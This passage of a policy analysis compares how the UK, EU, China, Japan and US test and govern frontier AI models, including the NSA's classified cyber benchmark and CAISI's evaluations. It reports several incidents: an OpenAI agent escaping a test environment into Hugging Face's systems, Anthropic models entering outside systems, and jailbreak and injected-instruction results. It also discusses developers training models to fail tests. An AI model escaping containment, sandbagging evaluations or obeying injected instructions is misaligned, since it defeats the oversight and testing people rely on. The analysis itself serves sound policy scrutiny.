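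That is a very short route from evaluators to a head of government, and an American equivalent would be hard to find under the current rules. But the warning was a forecast about the whole field, closer to an intelligence estimate than to a technical evaluation. Its two named signatories both run UK AISI, and it is not public whether they first consulted the NCSC or the intelligence agencies. The route also depends on the prime minister being willing to read such letters, since no rule obliges him to answer or publish them.

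#### What the missing statute means

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They praised UK AISI's work but noted that the institute is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment differs from the company's.

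If UK AISI found a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it. The institute could warn ministers, who could warn the public or tell departments not to use the model. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law.

The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that ministers would set the limits on acceptable risk, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could delay or prohibit a model's deployment and pause risky training. Keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI would presumably help UK AISI stay on good terms with developers, who might share less with testers who could also punish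 them.

Narayan had promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves open whether he thinks a law is necessary here. He also recalled in the speech that Britain's early laws protecting children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the government created inspectors to enforce them. UK AISI has roughly the opposite problem, because it has experts but no law to enforce.

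No law requires UK AISI to publish its findings either, but it publishes research, free testing software and a Frontier AI Trends Report, which combines results from many models. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung called the first edition the most robust public evidence yet from a government body on how quickly frontier AI is advancing. She was describing her own institute's work, though few governments have published anything comparable.

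### The European Union

The EU's AI Act leaves most testing to developers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Models released under an open licence are not exempt, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The American framework reportedly excludes open models.

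The AI Office supervises these developers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. All references to the AI Office in the Act are to the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* notes.

#### How an evaluation would work

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to evaluate a model itself. A case would go roughly like this:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and other information.
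2. It considers an evaluation, either because the answers do not show whether the developer is complying or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. A warning from the EU's scientific panel is one possible reason to investigate.
3. It consults the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state.
4. The Commission decides whether to use its own staff or appoint independent experts, who may come from the scientific panel.
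5. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission then requests access to the model, which can include its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains.
6. If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

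The fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office must consult the Board but does not need its agreement. For example, it could test a French company's model even if the French representative, backed by other countries, objected that the evidence was too weak. Article 92 itself sets no deadline for the Board's reply and does not require the AI Office to explain why it rejected the Board's advice.

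Skipping a consultation step would be riskier for the EU's AI Office than for a US agency. EU courts can annul a decision if the institution that took it ignored an essential procedural requirement, and a compulsory consultation can count as one. In 1980 the Court of Justice annulled a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener, because the Council of Ministers had adopted it without waiting for the European Parliament's opinion. The Council could reject that opinion but had to obtain it first. A developer could presumably use the same argument against a fine based on an evaluation that the AI Office had started without consulting the Board, but American companies have no such argument under Executive Order 14409.

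#### The scientific panel's alerts

The scientific panel has 60 experts. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons and identify the developer's point of contact.

The AI Office does not have to act on an alert. If the Commission wants to use its powers in response, it must first inform the Board, which is a weaker duty than consulting it. But if it responds with an evaluation under Article 92, the duty to consult seems to apply as well, since that article makes no exception for alerts.

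Members of the EU panel have a formal channel for raising concerns about a model, which is unusual. In the American and British systems, a worried outside scientist can publish a paper or telephone an official. An alert from the panel would also make it hard for the officials who receive it to claim later that they had not been warned. However, the panel has only the information that its members can find or the Commission shares with them, and the Act does not require anyone to publish an alert.

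The European Commission's AI Office is still working out how outside testing should be done. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the office held about how qualified and independent evaluators need to be. The office also asked for expert advice on "embedded evaluations" in the Commission's *Call for participants*. The term usually means evaluators working inside the developer.

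#### The exclusion of national security

The AI Act leaves responsibility for national security with member states, and it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. French or German intelligence agencies can therefore assess models for their own use without involving the AI Office.

The exclusion depends on what a system is for, so the AI Office can still study dangers that also concern security agencies. It could evaluate whether a publicly sold model helps people to build a chemical weapon. But Article 92 gives intelligence agencies no part in the evaluation, and the Act does not oblige them to share what they know. The EU also has no counterpart to the NSA to consult. A national government could ask its own security service for advice before its representative spoke at the Board, which may be the easiest way for secret evidence to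 influence the process.

#### What the EU has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

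According to Mondaq, the European Commission sent companies two sets of questions. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Arab 48 also reported replies from more than 30 companies, but described them as being about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate. If so, the safety inquiry may have involved far fewer companies.

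The AI Office then asked about particular incidents. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary explanations inadequate.

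It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Experts cited by Hardwareluxx doubted that the Act applied, but a Commission official said it could if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. The disagreement also affects models that developers use only internally.

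On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said requests for information always come first and investigations were possible.

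The Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation by early December, and the panel had issued no publicly known alert. There is therefore no public record of how the duty to consult the Board before testing a model works in practice. The powers were only four months old, and even unused they may lead developers to answer questions more fully, because a compulsory test could follow. UK AISI has tested far more models, though it has no legal powers.

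The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results or the Board's advice.

### China

China's main rules for public AI services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Seven government bodies issued them in July 2023, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The others included the ministries responsible for public security, industry and information technology, science and technology, and education. Each body supervises AI within its own field, and the measures include no procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

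In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Separate rules from 2018 require companies to submit such assessments to both the local internet regulator and the local police. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security therefore both receive assessments, although the CAC is more prominent in AI.

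The company does much of the testing itself or hires someone to do it. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 takes much the same approach.

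The Financial Times reported in July 2024, citing people involved, that local CAC officials were themselves testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data and safety procedures. The CAC can in effect keep a service off the market by declining to register it, which gives it more control over release than any American, British or European evaluator has.

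But these tests mostly show whether a model's safeguards work under ordinary questioning, not what the model could do without them. The Interim Measures also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, sometimes described as China's AI safety institute, launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing universities and research organisations, including Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Singer, Elmgren and Guest studied it for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025 and found that its main role was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. It had no authority to approve models and, unlike UK AISI, was not a central government testing laboratory. Some of its members do their own testing,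 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations of frontier risks, including cyber attacks and biological weapons.

Very little is public about classified assessment in China. The armed forces and the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, have obvious reasons to test both Chinese and foreign models, but no published rule specifies which of them leads, whether they consult the CAC, or what happens when they disagree. Outsiders can learn something from procurement notices and military journals, though these are better evidence of what the authorities want than of what they have concluded. The Chinese government may care about more than the political content that its public rules emphasise. The CAC publishes lists of registered services, but these do not include their models' scores.

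### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It focuses more on developing test methods and guidance than on evaluating particular models. In September 2024 it published a guide to what an evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming, and it has since released testing software. It has also taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including one that compared how well models' safeguards worked in different languages.

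A council of ministries and agencies guides the institute's work. Its members include the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat, the National Police Agency, and the ministries for defence, foreign affairs, communications, science and the economy. Public research organisations also take part. Security officials can therefore influence the institute's priorities from the start, much as members of the American TRAINS taskforce can influence a test's design. However, the council's role is to coordinate, and the published arrangements do not require its members to approve a finding about a model.

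Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a headquarters for AI policy, chaired by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act does not impose fines or allow the government to block a model. A developer that ignored the government's advice could still release its model, though it would risk its reputation and its relations with ministries. In Japan, those risks may influence developers more than the lack of penalties suggests.

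### The four answers for each jurisdiction

The table covers general-purpose models and public AI services. It leaves out classified assessments, for which none of the four publishes a full procedure.

| Jurisdiction | Who tests | Who must be consulted | Who decides | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, with developers' voluntary cooperation | Nobody by statute; UK AISI works with the NCSC and other security bodies in practice | Developers decide on release; ministers decide government policy | Trends reports, research and testing software; no duty to publish results |
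| European Union | Developers; the AI Office or independent experts in an Article 92 evaluation | The AI Board, before an Article 92 evaluation | The Commission can require access, request a restriction or recall, and impose fines; developers otherwise decide on release | A list of systemic-risk models is required; evaluation results are not |
| China | Companies or testers they hire, with further tests by CAC officials | No general consultation procedure in the Interim Measures; companies report to the internet regulator and the police | The CAC, through registration of public services | Rules, standards and lists of registered services, without test scores |
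| Japan | Developers; the AI Safety Institute supplies methods and joins international tests | No duty to consult on a particular model; ministries coordinate through the institute's council | Developers decide on release; the cabinet sets policy and the government can give advice | Guides, testing software and some joint test results |

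## The case for letting security agencies decide

None of these four governments openly lets an intelligence agency decide whether a commercial AI model is dangerous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the evaluators at UK AISI. The United States, by contrast, gave the decision on cyber capabilities to the NSA Director. Officials have publicly defended parts of that choice, and the rest of the case for it follows fairly directly from the NSA's ordinary work.

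### What the NSA can do that others can't

The NSA has experience breaking into foreign networks. After finding a software flaw, an attacker has to write code that exploits it, get that code onto the right machine, move from there to whatever is worth stealing, and avoid detection throughout. A civilian evaluator can score a model on each step in a practice network, but people who have run such operations know which steps usually cause trouble, so they can better judge whether speeding up a particular step would make much difference.

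The agency can also compare a model with what attackers already have. In the hypothetical case of the 50 simulated networks, the two bodies failed to address each other's points because nobody had run the same attacks with the tools that hostile groups use. The NSA watches those groups and has its own tools. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) describes reports that the agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing it with those tools.

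Security agencies can also help test models on secret networks. An unnamed official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies (Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026)). Testing on real systems avoids the guesswork of building a practice network to resemble them. Citing The New York Times, DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was also evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, work that a civilian testing centre could hardly do.

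Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that denying the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools would be "insane" (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Uren argued that the agency needs models from every American developer because nobody knows which company will lead next (*America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, 2026).

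Both argued for access, which an agency can have without having the final say. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too. David Sacks, who had opposed the May draft, praised the final order for its shorter review period, which is a separate issue from who gets access or who has the final say.

The main argument for having the NSA make the decision as well as run the tests is that its staff can check the evidence. If the agency tested a model against a foreign network and the Commerce Secretary made the determination, the Secretary would probably get a summary without the sensitive details, and Commerce staff could not repeat the test. The Secretary would in effect be approving the NSA's conclusion and taking the blame if it was wrong. Under the present rules, responsibility at least falls on the official whose staff saw the evidence. Letting the NSA decide is also faster, which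 helps when the government has a model for only 30 days.

This argument is serious but weaker than it seems. Presidents and cabinet secretaries regularly make decisions based on intelligence they cannot check, and dissents are recorded partly to help them. The argument also assumes that the agencies still have the expertise. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the NSA escaped the steepest staff cuts but went through a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025. CISA, which the NSA Director must consult, had lost a third of its staff.

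### How a classified benchmark works

The NSA has not described its benchmark, but the general method is known. Evaluators write a set of tasks, say 40, each with a clear sign of success, such as reading a particular file on a protected machine. They test the tasks' difficulty on skilled people and older models, then choose a threshold, perhaps 24 tasks. A new model attempts all 40, ideally with its safeguards off and with good elicitation, and the NSA Director declares it covered if it reaches 24. Outsiders learn at most whether the model was covered.

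There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. If they leaked, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model might then pass from memory. A developer could also train its model to fail those tasks to keep it out of the restricted class. Foreign intelligence services would learn which kinds of attack worry the United States and perhaps which software flaws it knows about.

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, but the order lets them ask whether a model in development would be covered. A company that asked about several versions of a model could narrow down the threshold from the answers.

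A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold, which is 24 of 40 tasks, or 60 percent. Suppose a model's true success rate on such tasks is 55 percent. If the tasks are independent, it would still reach 24 by luck nearly a third of the time. A model with a true rate of 65 percent would fall short about a fifth of the time. Using more tasks would make both errors less likely, but an official who hears only "yes" still couldn't tell whether the model solved 24 tasks or all 40.

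Any benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that this was happening to tests of hacking ability. Once most new models solve nearly every task, evaluators need harder tasks or the label stops distinguishing between models. Outside researchers tend to notice when a public test has reached this point, but the NSA has to notice for itself when a secret one has.

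### Who learns what

A developer may learn only that its model is covered. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA Director decide when to share more. Knowing only that the model is covered gives engineers little help in making it safer, since they don't know which abilities put it over the threshold. The order also gives them no way to appeal a result they think is wrong.

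Another agency could learn much more if its staff have the right clearances and the NSA lets them see the tasks and scores. They could then object, for example, that the tasks cover office networks but not the control systems of power stations. The order guarantees some officials a consultation but does not specify what the NSA must show them. An official who sees only the result can ask questions but would struggle to show that it is wrong.

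The public learns only what officials choose to announce and whatever leaks. The Mythos tests on classified systems show how poorly this can inform people. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, and gave General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The two accounts differ on the main question, whether Mythos got in. The NSA declined to comment.

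### The objections and the replies

Merve Hickok set out most of the objections in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), two weeks after Trump signed the order. Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. She accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but she objects to how much else the order leaves hidden.

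The NSA has published no criteria for judging AI models. Hickok points out that when the government judges drugs, vehicles or building projects, it publishes at least some criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. A defender of the NSA could reply that a foreign spy would gain much more from reading a hacking test than a drug-approval standard. That justifies keeping the test tasks secret, but not everything about the tests. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained information usable in an attack. The GAO published its findings in November but withheld the prompts and methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The NSA could likewise describe the kinds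 of skill it tests without releasing the tasks.

The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and Hickok adds that it gives the GAO no role. The order's defenders can correctly reply that the congressional intelligence committees already oversee the NSA in secret, and Warner, the Senate committee's vice-chair, had evidently heard about the Mythos tests. But most members of Congress do not sit on those committees, and those who do can't freely discuss what they hear. Publishing a yearly count of the models tested and the models covered would reveal very little secret information.

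Hickok objects that an intelligence agency will help decide which organisations get the most capable models first. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that early access could create a privileged circle and strengthen established firms. The critics somewhat overstate the NSA's formal power, since the order has developers choose partners with "the Federal Government" and names no agency. The NSA's advice could be valuable, because the agency may know which companies foreign hackers are attacking. Still, the early distribution of Mythos was not encouraging. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the preview version in April. CISA, which helps hospitals and water companies defend themselves, did not have it.

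The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could score as harmless and still help someone make a biological weapon. It also doesn't cover one of the two scenarios the GAO tested, a mass-casualty attack with explosives. Anthropic objected that the GAO's tests had too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. Defenders can fairly answer that the NSA should judge what it understands and leave biology to others, but Trump's order did not give the others a comparable job.

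Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is harder to separate from hacking. The OpenAI agent that entered Hugging Face's systems in July needed hacking skills. A cyber benchmark can show that a model can break out of a test environment, but not how likely it is to try without being asked. To assess that, evaluators have to watch what models do over long tasks with ordinary instructions.

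### An agency that judges a capability and wants to use it

Critics' biggest worry is probably that the NSA is also a customer. It tried Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which relays a Financial Times report. It is unclear whether the agency has used the model in live operations. The same Financial Times report said about half a dozen Anthropic staff were working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*. Rudd also heads Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, so the person who decides whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool also commands people who might want to use it.

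This conflict could bias the decision in either direction. Calling a model covered might help the NSA get it early and keep it away from rivals for longer while the agency looked for flaws in foreign systems. But an agency that depends on a model also has a reason not to start a process that might end with the model switched off. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the government restricted it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

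There is no public evidence that either motive has affected a determination. Since the determinations are secret, there probably wouldn't be.

Supporters think the NSA's skill comes from doing offensive work as well as judging models. An unnamed person close to Anthropic said that "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack" (WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026)). Supporters are at least partly right, because an agency that judged models without doing offensive work would lack much of the experience that makes the NSA worth consulting.

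The encryption warning of 2 December counts in the NSA's favour. The agency makes and breaks codes, so it had a reason to stay quiet about new ways of breaking them. Instead, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that it called the discoveries a "significant threat" and urged agencies that run national security systems to upgrade. But the AI companies had made the discoveries, so the NSA could not have kept them to itself. The joint statement also did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

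An older case counts against letting security agencies decide. In 2013 NIST, a civilian agency, advised people to stop using a random-number generator from its own standards, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a weakness in it. NIST had consulted the NSA, as the law requires for such standards, and apparently got advice that served the NSA's other job of intercepting communications.

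### How agencies vote on software flaws

The US government has faced a similar conflict before and has a procedure for it. When an agency finds a software flaw that nobody else seems to know about, it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it for spying. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides which. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, it works like this:

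1. The agency that found the flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they object, specialists from the agencies try to settle the matter among themselves.
4. If they fail, the case goes to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, which votes if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An agency that loses can contest the result through the National Security Council.

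Each year, the board reviews the flaws that the government keeps secret. Its members include Commerce, Energy, Treasury and State as well as Defense and the CIA. The NSA runs the secretariat, which gives it some influence over the paperwork, but it cannot settle a disputed case alone. The charter also requires members to consider factors such as how widely people use the product and how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw.

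A Windows flaw known as EternalBlue shows the danger of an agency keeping software flaws secret. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years before someone stole the agency's attack code. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, the thieves published the code in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. AI testing carries a similar risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

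The process has its own faults. Its meetings are secret, and agreements with outside partners can exempt some security flaws from review. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often the intelligence agencies get their way.

The precedent also only partly fits AI models. The board votes on choices between competing interests, but whether a model solved 24 out of 40 tasks is a question of fact that agencies should not settle by voting. Setting the threshold is much more like the board's usual work. A low threshold covers more models and costs developers more, while a high one gives defenders less warning. The agencies that would bear these consequences have a reasonable claim to a vote, and most of them currently don't even have a right to be consulted.

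The order does not mention the process. If the NSA finds new flaws in common software while testing an unreleased model, those flaws would presumably go to the board like any others. But developers provide such models under nondisclosure terms, and if those terms count as an agreement with an outside partner, the NSA might be able to keep some of them secret without a vote.

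## The case for a civilian technical evaluator

The Commerce Department's testing centre doesn't break into foreign networks, so it has no use of its own for a model that is good at hacking. That frees it from the conflict of interest that worries the NSA's critics, which is one reason to make the centre, or a body like it, the lead agency. The NSA would still run the tests that depend on secrets.

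The centre also specialises in measurement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes the centre's staff as widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Much of the skill in measurement is noticing when a test has gone wrong. When CAISI tested one Chinese model, for example, it checked that it could reproduce a score the developer had published, because a failure would have suggested a mistake in CAISI's own set-up.

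Companies may be more willing to share models with the Commerce Department than with an intelligence agency. A developer that hands over a model without its safeguards has to trust the recipient not to use it for other purposes, and its foreign customers may care who receives it. The evidence for this is thin. Five large developers have agreements with the centre, but Anthropic also ran tests of Mythos with US intelligence agencies.

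A civilian evaluator can assess several risks together, while the NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It can also publish its methods so that a university laboratory or the developer can repeat a test and object to it, which nobody outside the government can do with a classified benchmark.

### What the centre has done

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Both continued after the change of president. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), as reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI, the institute's successor, had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and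 Trump's AI Action Plan.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-deployment testing, further tests after release, and joint research. CAISI's announcement did not specify what a company must hand over or how early.

CAISI says it has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has published only a few of them. Outsiders can't tell how many were thorough and how many were quick checks, or what changed as a result.

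When CAISI tested models with reduced safeguards in the summer of 2026, it switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI place around their models but left in place the refusals the models had learned in training. Scores from such tests may still be a little low, because a model can refuse a task it could have done.

### Measuring the Chinese lag

The centre's best-known work compares Chinese models with American ones. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to publish such evaluations. They help show how far ahead the United States is, which politicians cite when they argue about export controls and whether American companies can slow down without falling behind.

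| Published | Chinese model | How it compared | Another main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | One US model cost 35% less for similar performance |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Solved 40% of tasks on one cyber benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
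| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Refused none of 10 tasks in writing attack code |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |

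The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows most clearly how CAISI turns test scores into a number of months. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine used tasks that developers could not have found online and trained on. One of these was PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

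CAISI then combined the scores with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with each of the five fields counting equally. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

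DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times better. If DeepSeek's model solved a kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimated the lag by finding when American models had been at DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

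DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months, a quarter of CAISI's estimate. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with the American ones on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but it did much worse on others the company had left out, including PortBench, where it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. This comparison is probably the best evidence for having a government evaluator, since an official who relied on the company's report would have underestimated the American lead.

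CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why a single estimate of a model's lag can mislead. GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its cyber ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused when CAISI gave it ten attack-code tasks with no openly malicious purpose. The publicly available versions of the stronger American models have filters that can block such work. A hacker might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a better American model, and anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals.

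CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after its release, a few days before the developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let people download it. CAISI (2026) called the work preliminary. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

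### Disputes over framing and method

CAISI's tests have been more careful than politicians' descriptions of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the first DeepSeek report, said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). An intelligence analyst would have to keep such a policy preference out of the assessment. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI", a phrase that prejudges the models before readers reach any results.

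Some of the results were still serious. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks.

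CAISI's measure of censorship is harder to defend as neutral. It counts how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and CAISI has published no equivalent score for official American ones. The measure can still be useful for comparing a model's answers across languages. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of the problem.

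The lag in months also depends on choices that other competent evaluators might make differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 percent on all three mathematics benchmarks, and the American models scored about as high, so a fifth of the total weight went to tests that could barely distinguish the models. Giving more weight to cyber would probably have lengthened the lag. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's score on the only cyber benchmark from a sample of the tasks. For Kimi K3, the overall cyber estimate came from a single benchmark, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error.

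Publication lets outsiders find smaller problems. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the browser benchmark in the report of 8 July and 24 percent in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later, which did not explain the change. The difference hardly matters to the conclusions, but it is larger than the margin of error in the first report. Nobody outside the NSA could find such a discrepancy in the NSA's scores. But PortBench is private for much the same reasons as the NSA's benchmark, so outsiders have to trust CAISI on one of its most revealing tests.

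Outside estimates of the Chinese lag are roughly in line with CAISI's. Mozilla put open models three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, and the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between a later GLM model and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The estimates cover different models and dates, so they are only a loose check on CAISI, but they make it unlikely that the centre invented the American lead to please its minister.

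These tests cover only models that Chinese companies have released. They give intelligence analysts a firm starting point for judging unreleased ones, though they may not change many minds. Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that numbers "don't drive decisions". She points out that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind for a year, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or winning.

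### How a finding reaches the security agencies

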